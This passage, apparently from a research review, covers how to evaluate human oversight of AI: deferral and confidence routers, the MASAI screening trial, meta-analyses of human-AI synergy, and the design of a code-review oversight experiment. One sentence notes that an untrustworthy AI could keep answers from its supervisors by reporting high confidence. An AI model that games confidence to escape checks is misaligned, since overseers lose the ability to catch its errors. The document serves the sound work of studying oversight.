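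Clinicians in the deferral group had to confirm, before they saw any deferrals, that a deferral did not mean the patient was free of the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some took it that way anyway, or that the diagnoses still on the screen drew their attention away from the missing ones. Tiredness could also have contributed, because clinicians always treated the patients without AI first. A group that worked without AI throughout would have shown whether it did.

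Among many differences between the two experiments, the AI in Bondi and colleagues' experiment deferred the whole decision, while the AI in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment deferred one diagnosis and displayed others. Replayed decisions can therefore make deferral look worse or better than it would be in use.

### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

The clearest success for deferral in AI oversight is in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). The task was to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The AI fact-checker searched the web and rated each sentence up to 50 times. Its final rating was the most common one, and its confidence was the share of ratings that agreed with it. Online participants rated the same sentences without the AI, and the researchers took a majority vote of about five people per sentence.

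| | All 1,918 sentences | 280 sentences handed over |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| Deferral | 89.3% | 71.3% |

The router handed people every sentence on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower. These sentences made up 14.6% of the total, and people were 10.8 percentage points more accurate than the AI on them, so overall accuracy rose by 1.6 points. The true gain may be somewhat smaller, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they report the result. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain, since routing also beat the AI alone at a range of other thresholds. The 89.3% is also a replayed result, because people had rated all the sentences without knowing which ones the router would hand over.

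Jain and colleagues then tested nine kinds of AI help, each with a different group of people, and compared them with a new unaided group. Unaided individuals scored 69.3% on the 280 sentences. The only help that significantly improved on this was a list of web searches and quotations from the pages found, without the AI's reasoning or verdict. People who saw it scored 73.3%.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
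|---|---|---|
| Searches and quotations | More accurate | No significant change |
| Searches only | No significant change | No significant change |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Much more accurate | Less accurate |
| Two opposing AI arguments | No significant change | No significant change |

When people saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict together, they were right 84% to 86% of the time when the AI was right, but they also followed it when it was wrong. Showing them the two opposing arguments, a simple form of debate, avoided this over-reliance but did not make them more accurate. That is weak evidence against debate in general, because the AI was not trained to argue both sides and participants had to read twice as much text as with any other kind of help.

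The searches and quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and from 61.5% to 64.0% when it was wrong. But the AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences, so the two unaided figures imply an overall score of about 67%, not the reported 69.3%. If the error is in the 71.3% figure, the true gain when the AI was right was closer to 5 points than 8.

In a further round, people who saw the searches and quotations reached 84.5% accuracy by majority vote on the 280 sentences, which raised the accuracy of deferral to 91.3%, from 89.3% in an earlier round. But the later round was open to everyone who had taken part before, so some participants had more practice, which Jain and colleagues acknowledge could have helped.

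Their last round suggests that it did. Unaided individuals scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first round, and deferral reached 90.3%, a rise equal to half of the 2-point gain that had seemed to come from the help. The searches and quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people significantly less accurate. An unaided group needs to work at the same time as the assisted one and have the same amount of practice, or researchers will attribute what people learned by themselves to the AI's help.

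### The router as a baseline

A router, which assigns each case to the AI or a person based on the AI's confidence, can score higher than either does alone, even though the two never interact. Researchers who already have human-alone and AI-alone arms on the same cases can calculate the router's score without running another arm. This calculation reuses existing answers, so it leaves out any effect of the deferral message. The know-or-defer rule is similar but divides cases by what the person knows.

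Suppose an oversight method on the fact-checking task had people question the AI about every sentence, and they scored 88.5%. This would count as synergy, because it is higher than both the AI's 87.7% and the people's 80.6%. But the router scored 89.3% and needed people for only 15% of the sentences, so the oversight method would have used far more human time to get a worse result.

On many other tasks, however, a router hardly improves on the AI. The best one in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone, a difference of about four questions out of 952. The researchers also picked that router after seeing the test results. On the questions where the AI was least confident, people scored 28.4% and the AI 37.7%, so giving people all of those questions would have lowered the total score. Deferral worked in Google DeepMind's study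 because the online participants were better than the AI on the sentences it handed over.

Confidence scores may also fail to identify the AI's errors. On the same study's three sets of questions about deception, a right answer was no more likely than a wrong one to have the higher confidence score, so using the scores to decide which cases to hand over was no better than choosing at random.

Shi and colleagues found the same difficulty on a wider range of safety tasks. A perfect router, which chose the correct source whenever either the people or Sonnet had the right answer, would have scored 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. Real routers achieved almost none of this gain. Across 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and human-AI pairing, they scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the two sources, even when the researchers picked the best rule for each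 combination after seeing the test results.

Giving people help before routing could make the final answers less accurate. On questions Sonnet had got wrong, the final answers were 7.2 points less accurate when people had seen Sonnet's candidate answers than when they had worked alone. On questions Sonnet had got right, routing removed most of the benefit of help, because the router was already using Sonnet's answer to many of them. Researchers who plan to combine help with deferral therefore need to test the two together.

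For oversight, the bigger weakness is that people never see the answers on which the AI is confident but wrong. Routing cases by the AI's own confidence also gives an untrustworthy AI some control over what its supervisors check, since it could keep an answer from them by reporting high confidence in it. Also sending people a random sample of the confident answers would at least show how often those are wrong.

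### The MASAI breast-screening trial

MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast-screening programme, tested using AI risk scores to determine how many radiologists read each mammogram. In the control group, two radiologists read each one, as is usual. In the other group, an AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The AI also gave the radiologists decision support, but it never cleared or recalled a woman by itself.

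Sánchez reports that in the first safety analysis, of 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women when they used the AI and 5.1 when they didn't, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. They recalled 2.2% of women with the AI and 2.0% without it, and 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm.

Later results were stronger. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives these figures:

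| | AI-supported reading compared with two radiologists |
|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower |
| Cancers found between screenings | 12% fewer (not significant) |
| Sensitivity | 6.7 points higher (significant) |
| Specificity | 98.5% in both groups |

Finding more cancers at screening is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The number of cancers that appear between screenings therefore matters too. If the AI helps radiologists find dangerous cancers earlier, fewer should appear before the next screening. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse on this measure, so the 12% reduction is encouraging but could be due to chance.

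Radiologists in MASAI knew about the AI and worked with it on real patients, so the results include any effect it had on their behaviour, which a replay of old readings would miss. The results are also much better than those of older computer-aided mammography software. But the trial changed both the number of radiologists and the information they had, so we can't tell whether the extra cancers detected came from giving risky mammograms more attention or from the decision support. A third group with the same division of readings but no decision support would have separated the two effects.

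The trial also had no AI-alone arm, so it shows that radiologists with the AI did better than radiologists without it, but not whether they did better than the AI alone. The risk scores don't directly show this either. A 44% cut in readings implies that about 12% of mammograms went to two radiologists, so an AI that recalled every woman with a score of 10 would have recalled roughly five times as many women as the radiologists did. In Norwegian data, what appears to be the same version of the software gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening and 45.0% of those found between screenings. An AI-alone arm would need a much stricter threshold, which would miss more cancers than a threshold of 10.

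Researchers could choose such a threshold and apply it to the saved scores, but they would not know the outcome for every woman. A woman whom only the AI would have recalled had no further tests, and a slow-growing cancer might not show up for years. ScreenTrustCAD, a study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, partly avoided this problem. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and any mammogram that the AI scored above a set level went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Some women flagged only by the AI could therefore get further tests to check whether it was right.

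## Pooled results across hundreds of experiments

Results differ on whether people with AI help can beat the AI alone. Bowman and colleagues' participants beat it by 10 points, but several later groups scored below the AI alone. In two meta-analyses, which average results across experiments, one team found that assisted people on average do better than people alone but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever is better. The meta-analyses are from 2024 and October 2026.

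### One scale for different scores

The experiments measure different things, such as accuracy, essay quality or minutes taken, so a meta-analysis first converts each result to a common unit. Both meta-analyses use Hedges' g, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. Suppose people average 60% alone and 65% with AI help. If the standard deviation is 10 points, g is 5/10, or 0.5. If scores vary less and the standard deviation is 5 points, the same gain gives a g of 1. Hedges' g also includes a small correction for experiments with few participants.

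By convention, a g of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The equivalent in percentage points depends on the standard deviation. A g of −0.23 is a loss of about 1 point if the standard deviation is 4 points, and nearly 5 if it is 20.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that scored people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They found 106 experiments, which yielded 370 effect sizes because many tested several kinds of help or used several measures. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as a supervisor would.

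| Assisted people compared with | AI stronger alone (249 effect sizes) | People stronger alone (121) | All 370 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.74 | +0.40 | +0.64 |
| The AI alone | −0.53 | +2.20 | +0.30 (not significant) |
| The better of the two | −0.54 | +0.46 | −0.23 |

Changing only the baseline moves the overall result from +0.64 to −0.23. If scores follow a bell curve, +0.64 means the average assisted person outscored about 74% of people working alone.

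The first and last rows have the same baseline in cases where people alone outperformed the AI alone, so +0.40 and +0.46 should match. They differ because of how the statistical model weights the data. When Vaccaro and colleagues analysed those 121 effect sizes separately, both estimates were 0.39.

The relative ability of the human and the AI was the clearest predictor of synergy. When the AI was stronger, which is the case that matters for oversight, the average loss was more than twice the overall average. Some loss is expected, because a stronger AI makes fewer errors for people to fix and gives more right answers that they can change to wrong ones.

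Results also varied widely between experiments, so the average synergy of −0.23 is a poor predictor of what the next experiment will find. For synergy, I², the share of the variation in results that chance in sampling participants can't explain, was 97.7%. The estimated standard deviation of the true effects was about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average loss. If the true effects follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between about −2.4 and +1.9, and roughly three in ten are positive even where the AI is stronger.

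### The update on generative AI

The 2024 search ended before most experiments with language models had appeared. For their October 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues built a system of AI agents that finds and screens papers, extracts the numbers, and repeats the search on a schedule. The update covers only generative AI, and its studies barely overlap with the earlier ones.

| | 2024 | 2026 update |
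|---|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Effect sizes behind that figure | 370 | 1,955 |
| Compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Effect sizes behind that figure | 370 | 171 |

The 1,955 effect sizes come from 420 papers. Both 2026 averages are statistically significant, but the synergy average is less stable. Eight of its 54 experiments had unusually extreme results, and excluding them shrinks the loss from −0.35 to −0.20.

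The two 2026 figures also describe different sets of experiments. The 2024 analysis included only experiments with an AI-alone score. The update dropped that requirement, and only about 9% of its effect sizes, from 54 of 451 experiments, had one. Researchers thus usually show that AI helps people without checking whether the people help the AI. Cost is rarely the reason, since running a model on the test questions is far cheaper than recruiting participants.

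Some of the missing scores were impossible to collect. The update took its first batch of studies from twelve earlier reviews, four of which were about education. Education studies often measure how much a student learned, and an AI-alone arm makes no sense for that outcome.

The experiments with an AI-alone arm may be unrepresentative, in which case the −0.35 overstates the loss on other kinds of work. This arm is easiest to add when the task is self-contained and has an answer key, and models tend to do well on such tasks. It is harder to add when a person has to gather the information first, as a doctor does in a consultation. Checking whether this biases the result would require the missing AI-alone scores.

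The +0.53 has a different weakness, because the people working alone may also have received less teaching. In *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, Barshay (2026) describes an audit by Patrick O'Neill, a community college professor, of 14 meta-analyses on AI in education. One underlying experiment compared nursing students who spent three hours a week with an instructor using AI to students who had no study sessions, so the gain could have come entirely from the teaching. Weidlich, Gasevic and colleagues warn in *ChatGPT in Education* that confusing the teaching method with the technology can make effects uninterpretable. Their example is a review by Deng and colleagues, one of the four education reviews that supplied studies to the update. The update applied its own entry criteria to those studies, but the criteria do not mention whether the control group received equivalent teaching.

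Studies with disappointing results may also go unpublished. A pooled analysis of the education meta-analyses, quoted by NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, found publication bias and extreme differences between studies. In both of Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analyses, smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which is a common sign of such bias. Neither found a significant pattern of this kind for synergy. Even if such bias existed, it would make synergy look better than it is, so it can't explain an average loss.

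### Why the better of two arms looks too good

Another bias works against the assisted arm. Both meta-analyses measure synergy against whichever scored higher in each experiment, people alone or the AI alone, and that higher score will often be partly due to luck.

Suppose people alone, the AI alone and assisted people would all score 70% in the long run, so the help makes no difference. Any one experiment measures each arm with some error. To keep the arithmetic simple, say that each arm's score is equally likely to come out at 66% or 74%. The two baseline arms then have four equally likely results:

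| People alone | AI alone | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 74% | 74% | 74% |
| 74% | 66% | 74% |
| 66% | 74% | 74% |
| 66% | 66% | 66% |
| **Average: 70%** | **70%** | **72%** |

The assisted arm still averages 70%, because its score isn't the higher of two assisted scores. Over many such experiments, it would appear to score 2 points below the baseline, even though the baseline is no better.

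*Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes the same effect, known as the winner's curse, in auctions and in choosing the best of several models. If the errors follow a bell curve and the two arms are truly equal, the higher score overstates the true value by an average of 0.56 standard errors. This would lower g by about 0.13 if each arm had the error of a 20-participant sample, and by about 0.06 with 100 participants.

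The bias nearly vanishes when one arm is clearly stronger, because chance then rarely changes which arm scores higher. With a standard error of 4 points and a true gap of 10, the bias is about a tenth of a point. The bias could account for part of the overall −0.23 if many of the experiments were small and had closely matched arms, but it is too small to explain the −0.54 in experiments where the AI was stronger.

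The same luck affects how experiments are sorted by relative ability. If the people working alone score low by chance, the experiment is more likely to count as one where the AI was stronger, and the gain from the AI's help also looks larger. This probably explains some of the difference between the gains of +0.74 and +0.40 over people alone. It can't explain the synergy found when people were stronger, because picking the higher score lowers that figure too.

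Designers of oversight experiments can avoid the problem because they usually know beforehand that the AI is stronger, so they can name the AI-alone arm as the baseline before collecting data.

### What goes with gains and losses

A moderator is a feature of an experiment that is associated with larger or smaller effects. Relative ability is one moderator, and Vaccaro and colleagues tested about a dozen others, including the type of task.

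In the 2024 data, assisted people did worse than whichever was better, the human or the AI alone, on decision tasks, where they chose among options or gave a number (−0.27). They did slightly better on creation tasks, such as writing (+0.19), but that gain was based on only 34 effect sizes and was not statistically significant. The difference between the two task types was significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in.

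Relative ability alone could produce the same difference between decision and creation tasks. Suppose the type of task has no effect, and synergy is −0.54 whenever the AI is stronger and +0.46 whenever people are. If the AI is stronger in 70% of decision tasks and 30% of creation tasks, the averages would be −0.24 and +0.16, almost exactly what the meta-analysis found. These percentages are invented, but they are consistent with the AI being stronger in about two thirds of all comparisons. In the update, too, the AI's lead over people was concentrated in decision tasks.

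Tasks with only two possible answers had an especially large average loss (−0.53), while tasks with more categories had none (+0.11). This is a concern for supervisors who have to label answers right or wrong, but here too the difference may just reflect a stronger AI on the two-answer tasks.

Dividing up the work looks more promising. In 2024 only three experiments had assigned parts of a task to people and AI in advance. One used a deferral system that sent each image to whichever party it expected to do better, and scored 84%, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In another, people edited summaries drafted by an AI, and the results were worse than the summaries people wrote by themselves. In the update, division of labour was associated with more augmentation (p = 0.005) and more synergy (p = 0.031). The second result is weak evidence because Vaccaro and colleagues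 did not correct for the number of moderators they tested. If they had tested ten that made no difference, the chance of at least one result that strong would be about 27%. Researchers may also divide the work mainly when they already know which parts each side does well.

In the 2024 analysis, whether the AI explained its output made no difference to either comparison. In the update, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, but Vaccaro and colleagues report no such link for synergy.

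Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and argue that explanations help when people can learn from experience. Synergy averaged +0.30 when participants saw explanations and were told the right answer after each case, and −0.31 when they saw explanations but got no feedback. Only the negative average is clearly different from zero, since the positive one rests on 24 effect sizes. Only ten of the 74 studies gave any feedback, and none varied it within an experiment, so those ten may have differed from the rest in other ways.

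Supervisors of an AI that outperforms every expert could not get feedback, so the relevant figure for oversight is the loss without feedback, even if feedback does cause the improvement. Berger and colleagues also examined three studies with trial-level data and found that participants given informative signals learned to follow an AI that was better than they were. Following it raises their scores but doesn't necessarily make them better at catching its errors.

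These moderator analyses all compare experiments that differ in many respects at once. To find out whether explanations or a division of labour cause synergy, an experimenter has to assign them at random while keeping the task, the people and the AI the same.

### How much carries over to oversight

Most of the 2024 experiments resemble oversight in one important way, because a person judged a case with an AI's answer available. But almost all the experiments measured only the quality or speed of the final output. The update treats a shorter completion time as better performance, so a supervisor who approved every answer without reading it would score well on that measure.

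A small average change can also hide a large loss of vigilance. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, help from Sonnet barely changed overall accuracy, but people caught far fewer of Sonnet's errors. A meta-analysis of only the overall scores would show almost no effect. In the same experiment, the help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on one set of questions and lowered it by 26 on another.

Vaccaro and colleagues recognised this problem in 2024. They suggested measures that weigh errors by how serious they are, and noted that people may be worth including if they prevent rare disasters, even when the AI is more accurate on average. Neither meta-analysis could pool such a measure, because few experiments report one.

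The pooled studies also lag behind current models. The update includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it leaves out the many oversight experiments available only as preprints. Automation shortens the wait between publication and pooling, but it doesn't speed up publication itself. For example, Everett and colleagues' trial with physicians came out in 2026 but tested GPT-4, a model from 2023.

In the 2024 data, average synergy rose from −0.56 for studies published in 2020 to +0.11 for those from 2023, which seemed to support the idea that better AI will turn the losses into gains. Recchia and colleagues point out that there was no overall effect in either direction for 2022–23. Judging by the update's −0.35, the improvement seems not to have continued with generative AI, although the two sets of studies differ too much for a firm comparison.

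The automated pipeline adds some uncertainty. Its agents screened 15,495 records and accepted 420 papers, while human researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. An auditing agent built on a different company's model agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions made after reading the full paper. It found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in another 30 papers. Even if the auditor missed nothing, finding no errors in 30 papers is consistent with an error rate of nearly one paper in ten. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the auditor may also make the same mistakes as the other agents, so its agreement does not prove them right.

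## Choosing the arms, cases and sample for an oversight experiment

Suppose researchers want to know whether software developers can supervise an AI that reviews code. Each question is whether a short program meets a written specification. The AI writes a two-page technical answer ending in "yes" or "no", and is right 95% of the time. The developers are right about 65% of the time on their own. Because there are only two possible verdicts, judging whether the AI's answer is correct amounts to answering the question. Researchers can therefore score people who never see the AI's answer on the same scale as people who do.

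They want to test critique as an oversight method. A second copy of the AI looks for faults in the first copy's answer, and the developer can question both copies before giving a verdict.

### The arms

The experiment needs three groups of people and one set of AI scores:

- People alone get the program, the specification and 30 minutes. They can run the program and search the web, but not use generative AI.
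- The AI alone gives its verdicts under one fixed prompt, which the researchers have tuned on other programs.
- In the plain-access arm, people also read the AI's answer, as in open consultancy.
- In the critique arm, people read the AI's answer and the critic's objections, and can question both.

Researchers can calculate three more baselines from the same data. A supervisor who always defers gets the AI-alone score. The know-or-defer rule uses an unaided person's verdict when that person was at least 90% confident, and the AI's verdict otherwise. This is better than estimating how much people know from their average score, because it counts confident mistakes and shows whether people know the answers the AI gets wrong. The confidence router uses unaided people's verdicts on the programs the AI would hand over. Researchers should choose both confidence thresholds on a separate set of programs.

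Medical trials usually test whether people do better with AI than without it (augmentation), but not whether the two together outperform both the person alone and the AI alone (synergy). *Randomized Controlled Trials of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice* (Lam, Cheung and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 39 trials that compared care with and without an AI tool, and in 36 of them the control group received standard care.

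| Comparison | What the difference measures | Likely mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| Critique and people alone | Whether the help improves people's verdicts | Crediting the method with errors people would have caught anyway |
| Critique and AI alone | Whether people improve on the AI | Calling supervision a success when approving everything would score higher |
| Critique and plain access | What the critic adds | Crediting the critic with a gain that came from reading the AI's answer |
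| Plain access and people alone | The effect of seeing the AI's answer | Overlooking that the answer made people worse at catching errors |
| Plain access and AI alone | What people add or lose without a special method | Blaming the critic for a loss that occurs without it |
| People alone and AI alone | Whether the AI is really stronger | Claiming that the method works on a superior AI |
| Critique and know-or-defer | Whether checking adds to what people already know | Mistaking prior knowledge for supervision |
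| Critique and router | Whether reviewing every case beats reviewing a few | Paying for far more human time than necessary |

For example, suppose people working alone give the right verdict on 55% of the programs that the AI judges wrongly. With plain access to the AI, they reject 35% of its wrong verdicts, and with the critic they reject 50%. The critic improves on plain access, but it only makes up for most of the harm done by showing people the AI's answer.

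The AI should also read the critique and reconsider its verdict. If it then scores as well as the people in the critique arm, the critic produced the improvement and the people weren't needed.

### Equal time and tools

People in the critique arm might spend ten minutes reading what the two AIs wrote. If they get those minutes on top of the usual 30, part of any gain could come from the extra time. Everyone should therefore have 30 minutes in total, including reading time, because the method requires that reading.

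The same problem arises in radiology. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) covers how to test software that marks suspicious areas on medical images. It recommends that readers in the control arm work the same way as those who use the software. It also warns that when readers examine an image unaided and then again with the software, the extra time may explain some of the improvement.

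Every arm should also have the same pay for accuracy and the same access to the web. The rule against other AI tools needs enforcing, because a developer who secretly asks a chatbot is no longer working alone. Recchia and colleagues had participants in their second study record their screens while doing research. They also allowed participants to pass the work to somebody else, and at least one did. A study of individual differences should forbid this.

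### Getting enough AI errors

If the AI is right 95% of the time, 200 randomly chosen programs will contain about 10 wrong verdicts, though chance could easily make it 4 or 16. A person's catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong verdicts they reject (*w* in the earlier formula). If someone caught 5 out of 10, their true catch rate could be anywhere from 19% to 81%.

The solution is to oversample errors. The researchers first run the AI on 2,000 programs whose correct verdicts they know, which costs little and yields about 100 errors. They then use all 100 misjudged programs and a random 400 of those the AI judged correctly. Each developer judges 20 of these 500 programs, including four that the AI got wrong.

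The AI's error rate in this test set is 20%, four times the real rate, so the raw scores are misleading. Suppose people in the critique arm accept 97% of the AI's right verdicts and reject 50% of its wrong ones:

| | AI alone | Critique arm |
|---|---|---|
| Test set, 20% AI errors | 80% | 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 50% = 87.6% |
| Reweighted to 5% AI errors | 95% | 0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 50% = 94.65% |

People seem to beat the AI by 7.6 points in the test set, but they score slightly below it at the real error rate. The scores of people alone, know-or-defer and the router need the same reweighting. Reweighting works only if the sample is random within each group. If researchers pick the most interesting AI errors, no weighting can recover the catch rate for ordinary errors.

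Adding more errors doesn't always help. Almost all of the overall score comes from programs the AI gets right, so the researchers also need a precise estimate of how often people change right verdicts to wrong ones. With the rates above, a sample with about 13% errors measures overall accuracy most precisely. Measuring the catch rate well takes more errors, and 20% is a reasonable compromise.

The FDA accepts test sets with extra cancers or extra difficult cases, but recommends against choosing cases according to how the software performed on them. Oversampling AI errors does this, but is hard to avoid in an oversight experiment. Reweighting the results corrects for the higher share of errors, but not for any change in how people behave when they see more errors.

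### How a higher error rate changes behaviour

People who keep finding mistakes will probably look harder for the next one. The paper *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more of an automated system's failures when it was less reliable. Even then, they detected fewer than people who did the task manually.

People tend to miss a larger share of events when those events are rare, as Wolfe described in radiology, and the effect can be strong. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. The students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells when only 10% of the images showed them, and a smaller share when they were more common. A catch rate measured at a 20% error rate may therefore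 be higher than the catch rate for an AI that errs 5% of the time.

Having several people vote may not help. If each of three people independently has a 48.9% chance of catching an error, a majority of them will catch it only 48.4% of the time. Larger groups do even worse whenever the individual chance is below one half. In Epping and colleagues' data, majority votes of seven people missed more of the cancerous cells than individuals did when those cells made up 10% of the images.

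A high error rate may also make people stop using the AI. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. They then had the participants bid for the chance to use the AI themselves, with a $0.50 reward if it succeeded. Average bids were $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21. Bids fell by less than a quarter when the error rate rose fivefold, so people responded to the errors, but not strongly. The experiment measured willingness to use the AI, and a higher error rate may affect people's ability to catch mistakes differently.

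A test set also shouldn't contain too many AI errors. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a paper on automated decision aids, cites earlier research suggesting that an aid that is right less than about 70–75% of the time can be worse than none. If half the AI's verdicts in the test set were wrong, the experiment would be testing a tool that people shouldn't use.

The best remedy is to measure the effect with a fourth group, which would use the critique method on sets of 20 programs with only one AI error per set. With 125 people in this group and 125 in the main critique arm, the comparison could detect a fall in the catch rate of about 13 points. It would miss smaller falls, so the main result would still need a warning that it may be too optimistic.

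What people are told matters too. *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, a study in the United States and Japan, told readers that the test set contained extra cancers, but not how many. In an oversight experiment, researchers could tell participants the AI's usual accuracy and add that the test set may contain a different share of errors. Practice programs should have the real error rate. In a field experiment, Epping and colleagues found that people missed fewer cancerous cells when such cells made up half of the images with feedback, although the share in the other images stayed at 20%.

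### How many people and how many programs

The result should apply to other developers and other programs, so the sample size has to allow for differences among both. Suppose the main test is whether the critic raises the catch rate by 10 points over plain access, from 40% to 50%. If every program appears in both arms equally often, the variance of the measured difference is approximately:

Variance = 2σₚ²/P + σ_d²/Q + 2σₑ²/(P·m)

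Here *P* is the number of people per arm, *Q* is the number of AI errors in the test set, and *m* is the number of those errors each person judges. The standard deviation σₚ measures how much people's catch rates differ, and σ_d measures how much the critic's benefit differs from program to program. The last term, which contains σₑ², covers the remaining random variation in single verdicts.

Data from Recchia and colleagues give a rough idea of the sizes. In their second study, the probability participants placed on the right answer varied much more between questions than between participants, with standard deviations of 0.85 and 0.29 on the log-odds scale. Near a 50% catch rate, these correspond to about 21 and 7 percentage points. The calculation below uses 7 points for σₚ, 0.205 for σₑ² and an assumed 15 points for σ_d, which a pilot study would have to check.

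An 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gain, with the usual 5% significance level, requires a standard error of about 3.6 points. Each person judges four AI errors:

| AI errors in the test set | People needed per arm |
|---|---|
| 10 | No number is enough |
| 20 | 755 |
| 40 | 159 |
| 100 | 108 |
| 200 | 97 |

With only ten errors, the differences between programs alone produce a standard error of 4.7 points, which recruiting more people can't reduce. In the last two rows, doubling the number of errors hardly matters. The design has 100 errors and 125 people per arm, so each of the 500 programs gets five verdicts in each arm. This gives power of about 85% and takes 3,750 hours of developers' time for the three main arms.

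An analysis that ignores variation between programs would require only 89 people per arm, even with ten errors. But if the critic helped on some programs and hurt on others, with no benefit on average, this analysis would falsely report a significant effect about 24% of the time instead of 5%.

Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 people for their second study after a simulation estimated a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of four right answers out of 48. Their main test compared participants' average scores, so its result applies to other people answering the same 48 questions. A secondary analysis also treated the questions as a sample, which is necessary for generalizing to new questions.

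### Testing for superiority and non-inferiority

In a superiority test, researchers check whether assisted people score higher than the AI alone. If the AI is right 95% of the time, assisted people can beat it by at most 5 percentage points. Researchers should name the AI-alone arm as the baseline in advance to avoid the winner's curse.

Researchers use a non-inferiority test to check whether people score at most slightly lower than the AI. Before collecting data, they choose the margin, which is the largest shortfall they would accept. People pass if the whole confidence interval for how far they score below the AI is under the margin.

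In the example, the critique arm scored 0.35 points below the AI after reweighting. With 125 people and plausible variation between people and programs, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −1.4 to +0.7 points. This result doesn't show superiority. It passes the non-inferiority test with a margin of 2 points but fails with a margin of 1.

A non-inferiority margin of 2 percentage points would allow errors to rise from 5 per 100 programs to 7, an increase of 40%. Researchers should therefore set the margin by judging how many additional errors are tolerable. A result that is "not significantly different" from the AI doesn't establish non-inferiority, since a very small experiment would almost always produce that result.

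A supervisor who approves everything is as accurate as the AI, so an oversight method should be tested on its catch rate as well as its overall accuracy. Its overall accuracy should be non-inferior to the AI's. Its catch rate should be higher than with plain access, and no lower than the rate at which unaided people judge the same programs correctly.

### Order, washout and crossover

The design above assigns each developer to only one arm. Imaging studies usually have the same readers work both with and without AI. According to the FDA, having every reader read every case gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases.

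In the first session of a crossover design, readers see half of the cases with AI and half without it. They swap the two halves in the second session. Practice, tiredness and any other effects of the session itself therefore affect both conditions equally. The sessions are separated by a washout, a break long enough for readers to forget the images. The FDA recommends at least four weeks. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a crossover study with nine readers and an average break of 45 days.

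Other studies keep the order fixed. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, five radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays under four conditions, always starting without AI. The AI's results were wrong for 12 of the X-rays. Reading without AI first keeps the AI from influencing the baseline, but anything the radiologists learn from practice helps them only in the later conditions.

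A washout works less well for code. Someone who has spent half an hour on a program may recognise it months later. People may also learn from the AI's answers what kinds of fault to look for, and a break doesn't erase that. Assigning each developer to only one arm avoids both problems and loses little precision, because differences between people make up only about 7% of the variance in this design.

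It would still be useful to record people's verdicts before they read the AI's answer. The FDA notes that readers may put less effort into the first reading if they know that help is coming. It suggests choosing some cases at random to be read only once, and telling readers which ones only after they have given a verdict. Recording a first verdict may also make people reluctant to change it, so a separate group should give these early verdicts.

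### When exposure to AI lowers the baseline

Working with AI may make people worse at working without it, in which case unaided people who also use the AI are a misleading baseline. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies from the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced software that highlights polyps. Once the centres had the software, they used it on some days and not on others. The study covered 19 endoscopists, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

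| Colonoscopies that found at least one adenoma | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 28.4% (226 of 795) | – |
| After the AI arrived | 22.4% (145 of 648) | 25.3% (186 of 734) |

An adenoma is a growth that can become cancerous. Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). A researcher who took the baseline from the second row would conclude that AI raises detection by 3 points, but detection with AI was 3 points lower than in the first row. Neither difference is statistically significant, but they show how the choice of baseline can reverse a result. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the control groups in randomised trials of such software may have had the same problem, which would make the software look better than it is.

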